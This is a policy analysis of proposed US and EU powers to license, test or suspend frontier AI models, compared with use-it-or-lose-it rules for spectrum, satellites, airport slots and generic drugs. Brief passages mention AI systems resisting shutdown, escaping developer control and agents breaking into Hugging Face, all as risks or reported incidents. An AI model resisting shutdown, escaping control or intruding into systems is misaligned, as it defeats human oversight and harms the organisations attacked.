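Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and companies would need its authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department would also have to approve each model before deployment. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate, and some decision-makers who acted recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years.

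The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence has attracted more attention than its approval rule. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities in the bill's definition of superintelligence include speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough to meet the definition, the ban might apply to existing models, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

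The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Government inaction would therefore have a greater effect than under an ordinary approval rule, because nobody could apply for permission if Congress passed the bill and then failed to fund the agency. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it.

### A duty to take part in tests

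Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included licensing in their 2023 framework, then introduced a testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and provide materials on request, which could include code, training data and weights. The bill would ban anyone from deploying a covered system without meeting these duties, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

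Like an approval rule, the bill prohibits deployment and imposes a heavy fine, but it sets no standard that a model must meet in the tests. A developer could learn from the Department of Energy that its model gives useful help with a biological weapon and still release it, so long as the developer had cooperated fully. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, within 360 days of the bill's enactment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

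The bill is less clear about what would happen if the department were slow. A developer that has handed over its weights and is waiting for the tests to start might already be "participating", and so free to deploy the model. If participation means completing the tests, the department could block a release indefinitely by never finishing them, and the bill would work like an approval rule with no standard for approval. A short amendment could settle this by letting developers deploy a fixed number of days after submission.

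The bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. A developer that ignored the programme and used its model only internally would still break the duty to take part, but not the ban on deployment.

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Congress has not passed the Risk Evaluation Act.

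### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed stop-order rule of the American bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers would have to publish a report on a new frontier model's capabilities and risks before or when they deployed it, but nobody would have to approve the report.

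Section 8 allows the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

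The word "imminent" restricts less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The risk has to be present, but the harm itself may be years away. A secretary could argue that a model able to help with a weapon presents such a risk as soon as it exists. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. The bill could avoid the dispute by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

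The secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, though the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and at the hearing the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary then has 30 days to decide.

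These time limits put pressure on the government. If the developer asks for a hearing on the day it receives the provisional order, the secretary must decide by day 30, and the order lapses by day 37 unless a final order has replaced it. If the secretary never decides, the provisional order expires on day 45 and the secretary can't issue a final one. The secretary also can't issue another provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

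A final order lasts for 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The government could therefore suspend a model for about 135 days before having to justify the suspension again. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a series of orders could eventually amount to a ban.

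The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise, and the court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing, but in court the developer has to show that the secretary acted unlawfully. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

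The orders can restrict more of a company's activities than most licensing proposals, including training and internal use as well as release. They normally cover altered versions of the model, so fine-tuning the model and renaming it would not usually avoid an order. They also cover later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

The weakness is in how the government would learn of a danger. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both measured over three years, would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. That organisation could access the developer's records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Smaller developers would have no such organisation watching them. Large developers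 in the next tier down would report catastrophic risks themselves, but the government might not learn about a model from one of the smallest frontier developers until the developer published its report on release day.

Crowell & Moring counted 11 bipartisan co-sponsors for the bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan then began to rewrite it, possibly without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. On 19 November she released a section-by-section outline, but not the full text. The new version would let stricter state laws survive and require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

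### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress in October 2026. Under the draft, the commerce department could not halt a model itself but would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending the model.

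The grounds are similar to those in the FRONTIER Act but narrower. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. As Baker Botts describes it, help with a chemical weapon would not be enough. The FRONTIER Act also arguably doesn't require the harm to be near-term.

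Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused that much damage. The government might still have been able to use the power, because the draft concerns the risk of harm, and a small incident can be evidence of a larger danger. But the lack of such damage in these incidents suggests that judges would have to act on predictions, and a judge with no technical staff might find it hard to choose between the government's expert and the developer's.

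Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. These reviews and reports could give the department good evidence, but the department would still have to persuade a judge to act before the model caused harm. A judge might act within a day if the case were obvious. In a disputed case, the model would remain available while the two sides argued, unless the judge granted a temporary order against it.

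Anthropic has an obvious interest in involving a judge, because the government had suspended its models without a court order earlier that year. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since the same protection would apply to its competitors. The draft remains a private document that nobody has introduced as a bill, and it competes with several other proposals.

### The European Commission's powers

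The European Union already has the power to stop general-purpose models. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, carries systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval to put the model on the market.

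These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

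The article uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The article sets no maximum duration for a withdrawal, whereas the FRONTIER Act has a 90-day limit.

The Commission has a lighter burden of proof than the commerce secretary would, because it can act on a provider's failure to assess a danger properly without first showing that the danger is real. Its power falls between approval and an ordinary stop order. The provider can release its model without permission, but it must have done the safety work and be able to prove it when the Commission asks.

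If the Commission does nothing, the model stays on sale. The European rules also focus on models that providers place on the market, so they give the Commission much less control over a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The American bill is stricter about internal use.

### The events of June 2026

While Congress debated these powers, the US government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market without them. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up an arrangement under which developers would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, so the order was weaker than the Risk Evaluation Act's testing rule.

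Later that month, the government imposed export-control restrictions that took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline from 12 June to 1 July. The 19-day suspension was well within the 45 days the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. But Anthropic had none of the bill's protections, such as an early hearing where the government would have had to produce its evidence.

Export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require licences for exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, so it had to justify the restrictions on those grounds. The rules can also affect customers inside the United States, because they treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. A company that can't tell which of its users are foreign nationals may have to cut off everyone.

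The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedures for judicial review of federal agencies. This helps explain the secrecy that the Cato Institute complained about. Officials may have had good reasons that they could not disclose without revealing how to misuse the models. But the same secrecy would protect a bad decision, and outsiders cannot reliably tell the difference.

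President Trump has presented existing powers as a reason not to create new ones. In September he said that current authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). His administration has favoured voluntary commitments, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. On this view, the government can compel developers to act in an emergency without subjecting them to a permanent approval process.

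Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the result as a de facto licensing system. That description is persuasive as far as developers' incentives are concerned. A developer may legally refuse to give the government early access, but since June it has known that officials can shut down its model without going to court. Refusing a voluntary request therefore looks risky, and a developer may also delay a release because an official has privately expressed doubts.

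In some ways, voluntary review is worse for developers than a licence. A licence sets out what the holder may do, and the government usually needs a stated reason to withdraw it. A developer that cooperates with a voluntary review gets no such assurance, and the public doesn't get the assurance that a certificate would provide.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent a repeat. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could argue that the provision didn't apply if it said it was restricting a model to keep ordinary commercial technology from a rival country. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was really a substantial part of the reason.

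### Whether model release is protected speech

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance, instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has not decided whether this presumption applies to orders that block the release of an AI model, and the answer could determine which of the three rules Congress can adopt.

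Developers can begin their argument with cases about computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish encryption software, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in 1999 that his source code was expression and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could rule again. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, though it did not strike down the export rules.

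A developer could also argue that it decides what its model will and won't say, as an editor does, and that users have a right to receive the answers. If officials can reject a model because of its answers, they can reject it because they dislike the politics of those answers. China's review of political content is an example of what the presumption is meant to prevent.

The government's best reply is that some of what a model does, such as breaking into a computer, is conduct rather than speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that software for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against its distribution, because the order was aimed at what the software did. A rule aimed at a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could rest on the same distinction. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge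 in Florida also declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The distinction works less well for biological weapons. A model that explains how to make a pathogen more infectious is dangerous because of the information in its answer. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving certain expert advice to terrorist groups as a restriction on speech, because the ban depended on what the speaker said, but upheld it. The government may therefore be able to restrict dangerous advice even when the First Amendment applies, if it has a strong enough reason.

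Courts have also left room for emergencies. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order against a newspaper but said that the government could stop somebody from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Forty years later it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A developer of an open-weight model might similarly argue that blocking its release would achieve little if an equally capable foreign model were already available.

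If releasing a model is protected speech, the licensing procedure matters greatly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film licensing, the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof. Any restraint before the court's decision must be brief, and the decision must come promptly. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not need all of these safeguards, though it does need clear standards and a route to court.

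An approval rule would face the greatest difficulty under *Freedman*, because the developer would have to prove its case and stay silent until an agency decides. Mark and Scher nevertheless think a well-designed approval system would probably survive. They may be right if the criteria concern what a model can do and the statute limits how long the agency can take. A general power to refuse models that are biased or misleading would be much harder to defend.

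A stop order against future distribution is also a prior restraint. Anthropic's draft comes closest to what *Freedman* requires, because the government would have to persuade a judge. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable because courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except for claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. A developer that accepted the law but argued that a particular order violated its freedom of speech might have to wait weeks for review. The bill's sponsors could fix this by allowing immediate review of such claims.

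Voluntary arrangements can raise the same question. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were legally free to ignore the notices, but the Supreme Court treated the practice as censorship. A developer that delayed a release because officials had threatened further export controls could rely on this case. The developer would still have to prove the threat and show that releasing a model is speech.

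### The Senate draft and the next Congress

The leading Senate proposal has not settled who should bear the burden of proof. According to Reuters, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Senator Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" in September 2026. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Under these reported terms, developers would have to justify themselves only after the government asked.

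The senators also discussed a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported that federal courts would have a role, but the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government itself would hold. If the government had to win in court before blocking a release, the draft would resemble Anthropic's. If it could block the release and leave the developer to sue, the model would stay off the market during the case.

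By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). They do not appear to have introduced one since. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that in early December Congress still had no consensus on what a final law should contain.

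The Risk Evaluation Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar bill will expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto.

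These numbers make a compromise more likely, probably a stop-order rule or mandatory testing. The Associated Press's list of leading ideas includes federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and a "kill switch" that would let companies shut down their own systems. It does not include approval before release. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This is the weakest form of stop order, because the government could not act until the catastrophe had begun.

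Many advocates of stronger regulation also leave the choice open. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (ARI 2026) asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment. But they did not say whether a developer whose model did badly would need permission to release it, or whether the government would have to go to court to stop the release.

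## Use-it-or-lose-it conditions where licences are scarce or block others

A deployment deadline is one kind of use-it-or-lose-it condition, a rule that withdraws a right if its holder doesn't use it. Such conditions are common for mobile spectrum, satellites and airport slots, and a version applies to generic drugs in the United States. They exist in these fields because a company that leaves its right unused can stop another company from doing something useful.

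A use-it-or-lose-it condition has to define what counts as use and how long the holder has to begin. It also needs a penalty for failing to do so and, usually, grounds on which the regulator will allow more time. Some regulators require a bond, a financial guarantee that the holder forfeits if it doesn't meet the condition. A weakness in one part can make the others ineffective. A six-year deadline has little effect if the regulator extends it on request, and the threat of losing a licence is much weaker if the holder can sell it just before the deadline.

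### Mobile spectrum and the EchoStar inquiry

Two mobile networks that transmit on the same frequencies in the same place interfere with each other. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore usually gives one company the exclusive right to a band in each area and requires it to build a network there. In the 600 MHz band, for example, the holder must normally cover 40% of the area's population within six years and 75% within twelve. A holder that misses the six-year target has both its licence and its final deadline shortened by two years, and one that misses the final target loses the licence. The FCC extends deadlines for causes beyond the holder's control, but not for failure to raise money or order equipment.

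EchoStar had a tighter schedule. Its Dish Network business took on special obligations in 2020, when it bought assets from T-Mobile as part of T-Mobile's merger with Sprint. These required it to offer 5G service to at least 70% of the population in its licensed areas by 14 June 2025, according to TV Tech's *FCC Opens Review of EchoStar’s 5G, Satellite Spectrum*. In September 2024, FCC staff extended that deadline to 14 December 2026 for four blocks of spectrum and set the final construction deadline at 14 June 2028, as Fierce Network's *EchoStar* reports. Staff granted the extension three days after EchoStar requested it, without seeking public comment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar’s 2 GHz Spectrum Rights*. VTel Wireless, a small operator in Vermont, asked the FCC to reconsider the decision.

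Brendan Carr, who had criticised the extension at the time, was FCC chairman by May 2025 and opened an inquiry. In a letter quoted in Fierce Network's *FCC questions EchoStar about how it's using 5G spectrum*, he wrote that the obligations were meant "to prevent spectrum warehousing" and to widen access to mobile service. EchoStar had filed evidence that it met a new obligation due in December 2024, but Carr said questions remained. He warned that the company could lose its licences and have to make large payments if it failed to meet its obligations, according to Communications Daily's *Carr Opening Investigation Into EchoStar's 5G Buildout* (2025). Spiwak (2025), in *The Curious Case of Brendan Carr Versus EchoStar*, read the letter as a threat to revoke a significant portion of EchoStar's spectrum.

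Part of the dispute was about what counts as use. A coverage rule measures where a phone could get a signal, but SpaceX, which wanted the spectrum for satellites, had complained in April that EchoStar barely used one of its bands to serve customers. Both sides could have been right, because a network can reach most of the population and still carry very little traffic.

Trade groups objected to Carr's inquiry. Incompas argued that the extension followed long-standing precedent and that reopening it would damage regulatory certainty and disrupt investment, according to Communications Daily's *EchoStar Finds Allies and Faces New Questions in Twin FCC Probes* (2025). This is a serious objection, because investors are unlikely to pay for a network if a new chairman can cancel a timetable the FCC has already agreed to. The objection would be stronger if the FCC had let EchoStar's rivals comment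 before it agreed to the extension.

The FCC never decided whether EchoStar had failed. The company withheld about $509 million of interest payments due in May and June 2025, then agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX. On 8 September, the day after EchoStar signed its agreement with SpaceX, Carr closed the inquiry and declared the build-out obligations satisfied, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Ends EchoStar Probe in Light of AT&T, SpaceX Airwave Sales* (2025). The FCC approved both sales in May 2026, which were worth $42.6 billion in total according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026).

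The inquiry probably helped move underused spectrum to companies that wanted it. AT&T received special permission to use one of EchoStar's bands before the sale closed, and within weeks it had the band working at 23,000 sites. The FCC (2026) says in a news release that this raised 5G download speeds by up to 80%. The FCC has an interest in making the deal look good, but the speed of AT&T's deployment is still good evidence that another company could have used the band earlier.

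The outcome was an odd sanction, though, because EchoStar was accused of warehousing spectrum and then received billions of dollars for its licences. Another holder might reasonably conclude that it can wait for its spectrum to rise in value and sell if the regulator becomes impatient. One of the buyers had complained about EchoStar a few weeks before the inquiry began.

The FCC also changed what counted as use. Its order on the SpaceX sale, *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., and EchoStar* (2026), waived the duty to build a ground network and let SpaceX meet new milestones by connecting phones directly to satellites. SpaceX expected to take over the licences around 30 November 2027, almost two and a half years after EchoStar's original deadline. AT&T also received a waiver for the 600 MHz band, but the FCC (2026) imposed stricter deadlines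 than the company had proposed.

The condition was expensive for EchoStar as well. Between 2020 and 2025, its subsidiary DISH Wireless and some affiliates spent more than $13 billion on the 5G network that the licences required, according to an FCC (2026) document about the subsidiary's bankruptcy. Tower companies sued over their contracts, and the FCC made EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion in case they won. A build-out rule can push a company into building a network it cannot afford to run, and its suppliers may bear part of the loss.

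### Satellite milestones and Amazon's constellation

Satellites can share frequencies more easily than networks on the ground, but an operator's place in the queue still matters. The FCC groups many applications for constellations into "processing rounds". For ten years, constellations from a later round must protect those from an earlier round against interference. Companies in later rounds may therefore have to plan around satellites that are never launched.

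The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), which replaced its satellite licensing rules in July, repeats an existing definition of warehousing as the retention of "preemptive rights to use spectrum and orbital resources" by a company that doesn't intend to build the system, isn't fully committed to it, or discovers later that it can't. Under the last condition, a company can warehouse spectrum without any plan to harm a rival.

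The FCC granted Amazon a licence for 3,236 satellites in July 2020 and later reduced the total to 3,232 at Amazon's request. Amazon had to have half of them operating by 30 July 2026 and the rest by 30 July 2029. Under the rules then in force, missing the halfway date would have capped the constellation at the number already in orbit. Amazon had 331 in orbit in early June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* (2026), so it needed another 1,285 in less than two months to meet the first deadline.

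Amazon had asked in January for two more years, or for a waiver. It blamed a shortage of rockets, bad weather, technical problems and the priority given to government launches. It also pointed to the more than $10 billion it had invested and a factory that could make 30 satellites a week. SpaceX opposed the request and asked the FCC to move the missing satellites to a later processing round. It argued that other operators had made their plans assuming the FCC would enforce the cap.

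The FCC's decision, *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), left both dates in place but waived the cap at the halfway point. Amazon could keep launching, but satellites that entered service after 30 July 2026 would temporarily lose their priority over constellations from future rounds. They would regain it when half the constellation was operating or on 30 March 2028, whichever came first. Amazon could bring the March 2028 date forward to 30 October 2027 by certifying that it had built enough satellites and bought enough launches to reach the halfway mark. It would still forfeit its bond for missing the milestone.

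This was a sensible result. SpaceX was the only company selling low-orbit broadband to American consumers, so a permanent cap would have protected it from its most important new competitor, even though the rule was intended to stop idle licences from blocking newcomers. A drawback is that the FCC gave weight to how much Amazon had already spent. If large investments make a waiver more likely, the richest companies will be held least strictly to their deadlines.

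The bond can't have had much influence on Amazon. Under the old formula, a constellation's operator owed

A = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × D/2192

where D was the number of days since the grant, up to 2,192, or six years. The amount therefore rose from $1 million to $5 million, at most 0.05% of what Amazon said it had invested. A bond that small might deter a start-up from making a speculative application, but not a company of Amazon's size.

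In July, the FCC permanently adopted a similar approach to missed milestones. Companies can choose whether to join a processing round. Those that join still face deadlines of six and nine years and must post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as they launch satellites and reaches zero at 90% deployment. A company that misses the six-year milestone can keep launching but moves to a later round. For example, a constellation from the 2027 round with a licence dated 1 July 2027 would move to the 2033 round. Missing the nine-year milestone still caps the constellation.

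Operators whose constellations don't join a round post no bond and have up to fourteen years to launch all their satellites. The FCC reasoned that a company without priority is less likely to harm others by holding spectrum it doesn't use. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026) similarly explains the bond as a burden on operators that benefit from priority. Viasat, a satellite operator, objected that longer deadlines would encourage companies to apply for inflated constellations that smaller rivals would have to accommodate. The FCC disagreed, and added that annual fees would still make idle licences costly.

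The FCC also matched the strictness of its deadlines for other satellites to how much an unused licence would block other operators, and did so more closely than any other regulator described here. It had proposed abolishing the five-year deadline for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, but kept it after several operators objected that an idle licence would tie up an orbital position. It set no deadline for craft with short, specific missions that seldom block other operators, such as servicing satellites or travelling to the Moon.

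The FCC sometimes grants a licence on condition that the operator completes another step, such as coordination with federal agencies. Under the order, the deadline runs from the conditional grant, because operators could otherwise gain time by leaving the condition unmet. Satellite companies therefore bear the risk of official delay, though they can usually absorb a few months of delay in a six-year schedule.

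### The 80 per cent rule for airport slots

A slot is permission to land or take off at a busy airport at a particular time. The European Union's 1993 slot regulation lets an airline keep a series of slots for the same season the next year if it has used at least 80% of them. An airline with one weekly slot in a 31-week summer season would have to use it at least 25 times. If the airline falls short, the slots return to a pool, and newcomers have first claim on half of the pool. The United States has a similar rule at a few congested airports in New York and Washington.

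The regulation excuses some missed flights, for instance when an airport closes or the authorities ground a type of aircraft. These exceptions were not enough for the pandemic, so the EU suspended the 80% rule in 2020, partly so that airlines would not fly empty aircraft to keep their slots. It then reintroduced the rule in stages, with a threshold of 50% in 2021 and 80% again in 2023.

The 80% rule is good at preventing idle slots, but it does little to help newcomers get into a full airport. An airline that keeps using its slots can hold them indefinitely, so very few are left in the pool at an airport like London Heathrow. Newcomers often have to buy slots from other airlines. In 2016, Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair at Heathrow.

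### Generic drugs that kept other generics out

Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wants to sell a generic drug before the patents on the brand-name version expire can tell the FDA that the patents are invalid or that its product doesn't infringe them. The brand's owner often sues. If the challenger wins, every other generic company benefits, so each has a reason to let another pay for the lawsuit. Congress therefore rewarded the first challenger with 180 days of exclusivity, during which the FDA can't give final approval to later challengers.

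Originally, the 180 days began when the first challenger started selling its drug or when a court ruled against the patents, whichever came first. If neither happened, the period never began, so it never ended. A brand company could pay the first challenger to settle the case and stay off the market, and the unused exclusivity would then keep the other generics out too. This practice is known as "parking".

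The heart drug Cardizem CD is the best-known example. Andrx was the first company to challenge its patents. In 1997 it agreed with the brand's owner, Hoechst Marion Roussel, to hold back its generic and not to give up its exclusivity. The FDA approved the generic in July 1998, but Andrx did not sell it until June 1999. Hoechst paid Andrx almost $90 million. Later generic companies had to wait while Andrx kept its product off the market. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that the agreement was illegal.

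Congress changed the rules in December 2003. The 180 days now begin only when a first challenger starts selling, but it can forfeit them. The law lists several causes, including an agreement that a final decision finds to violate antitrust law and, with some exceptions, failure to get tentative approval within 30 months. Failure to market is the cause that most resembles a deployment deadline. Let A be the date of approval, S the date of the application and E the date when the patents stop being an obstacle, usually because a court has made a final decision against them. The deadline is then the later of

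- the earlier of A + 75 days and S + 30 months, and
- E + 75 days.

Suppose a company applies on 1 January 2020, receives approval on 1 March 2022, and agrees with the brand's owner not to sell until 2028. The first line gives 15 May 2022. If another generic company wins a final court decision on 1 June 2024, the second line gives 15 August 2024. The later date applies, so the first company must start selling by 15 August 2024 or lose its exclusivity. If nobody wins such a decision, E never happens and this rule sets no deadline.

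The FDA acknowledged this gap as early as 2008. In a decision about the anti-nausea drug granisetron, it said that a first challenger could settle without a court ruling on the patent and that later companies might be unable to force a forfeiture. A brand company can make such a ruling harder to obtain by not suing the later challengers. In the same year, a federal appeals court allowed Caraco, a later challenger, to continue its case even though the brand's owner had promised not to sue it. That gave later companies a way to start the clock, but only by paying for a lawsuit. Many settlements also let the first challenger launch early if another challenger is about to win, which preserves the first challenger's exclusivity.

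The reform was still an improvement, because a company that can't get its product ready can now lose its exclusivity. Forfeiture for missing the 30-month target has been more common than forfeiture for failure to market. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court also made it riskier to pay a challenger to stay off the market. But Congress attached the marketing deadline to an event that the companies involved can help to prevent. The FDA has since asked for a simpler rule, under which the 180 days would begin once the exclusivity was the only thing blocking a later generic's approval. An AI deployment deadline that ran from certification would, like the current rule, depend on an event that the companies involved could help to prevent.

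### What an unused right keeps from others

The conditions differ greatly in how much use they require and in what the holder loses.

| Right | What counts as use | Period | Grounds for more time | Sanction | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoStar's mobile licences | 5G service for at least 70% of the population in the licensed areas | Until 14 June 2025, later 14 December 2026 for four blocks | Causes beyond the holder's control; EchoStar negotiated its extension | Possible loss of licences, plus payments | None |
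| Amazon's constellation, old rules | Half the satellites operating, then all | 6 and 9 years | Unforeseen causes beyond its control, or an overriding public interest | A cap at the number in orbit, which the FCC replaced at the halfway point with a temporary loss of priority | $1 million, rising to $5 million |
| Constellations with priority, new rules | Half the satellites operating, then all | 6 and 9 years | As above | Later priority after 6 years, a cap after 9 | $10 million, falling to zero at 90% deployment |
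| Constellations without priority, new rules | One satellite, then 10%, 50% and 100% | 7, 9, 12 and 14 years | As above | End of the licence if no satellite is operating, otherwise a cap | None |
| Geostationary satellites, new rules | The satellite in operation | 5 years | As above | End of the licence for a missing satellite | None |
| EU airport slots | At least 80% of a series | One season | Airport closures, grounded aircraft and similar events | Slots return to the pool | None |
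| First generic's exclusivity | Selling the drug | 75 days from approval or 30 months from application, or 75 days from a patent ruling if later | None for failure to market | Loss of exclusivity, but not of the right to sell | None |

These rules make sense only if an unused right prevents somebody else from using it, such as another mobile operator, a later satellite constellation, an airline waiting for a slot or a second generic drug company. Taking the right away must also let somebody else use it, as happens when airport slots return to the pool or the FDA approves the next generic.

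Scarcity can justify a deployment deadline for an AI licence only if an idle licence would prevent another developer from doing something and ending the licence would remove that obstacle. If either condition is not met, a government would need some other reason for the deadline.

The generic-drug rule and the Amazon decision also suggest a milder sanction, which removes the holder's power to hold up others but not its permission to operate. A first challenger that forfeits its exclusivity can still sell its drug, and Amazon can still launch its satellites. A regulator concerned only with blocking has no reason to impose a harsher sanction.

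### Whether a frontier AI licence passes the test

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that AI algorithms are not scarce like the airwaves, because anyone can download free models that are good enough for many purposes. He opposes licensing large developers partly because the spectrum licences he oversaw restricted competition and enriched the companies that held them. Build-out conditions were already common while he was chairman, so they evidently did not overcome his objections.

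Wheeler's point about scarcity is right for models that anyone can copy, but frontier licences could still be scarce if a government limited their number or tied them to something in short supply.

If a government issues a licence to every developer that qualifies, an idle licence blocks nobody. If one company obtains a licence and never releases a model, the public may lose something, but a second company can still meet the same requirements, get its own licence and release a model. None of the licensing provisions described earlier caps the number of licences, so the proposals appear to fall into this category and fail the test. Expensive requirements can still keep small companies out, but cancelling an idle licence would not make those requirements cheaper to meet.

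The regulator's time could still be scarce under this design. If an agency can examine only four models at once, a company that submits one it has no plan to release will make another company wait. If the agency reviewed applications strictly in order, one unready applicant could hold up everyone behind it, as with parked exclusivity for generic drugs. A deployment deadline would come too late to help, because the reviewers would have finished their work before the licence was granted. Charging a deposit for each application and letting the agency pass over applicants that aren't ready would work better.

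A use-it-or-lose-it condition is clearly justified when the number of licences is fixed. If a government issued only five and one holder did nothing, a qualified sixth company could not get a licence even though only four were in use. Ending the unused licence would free it for the sixth company.

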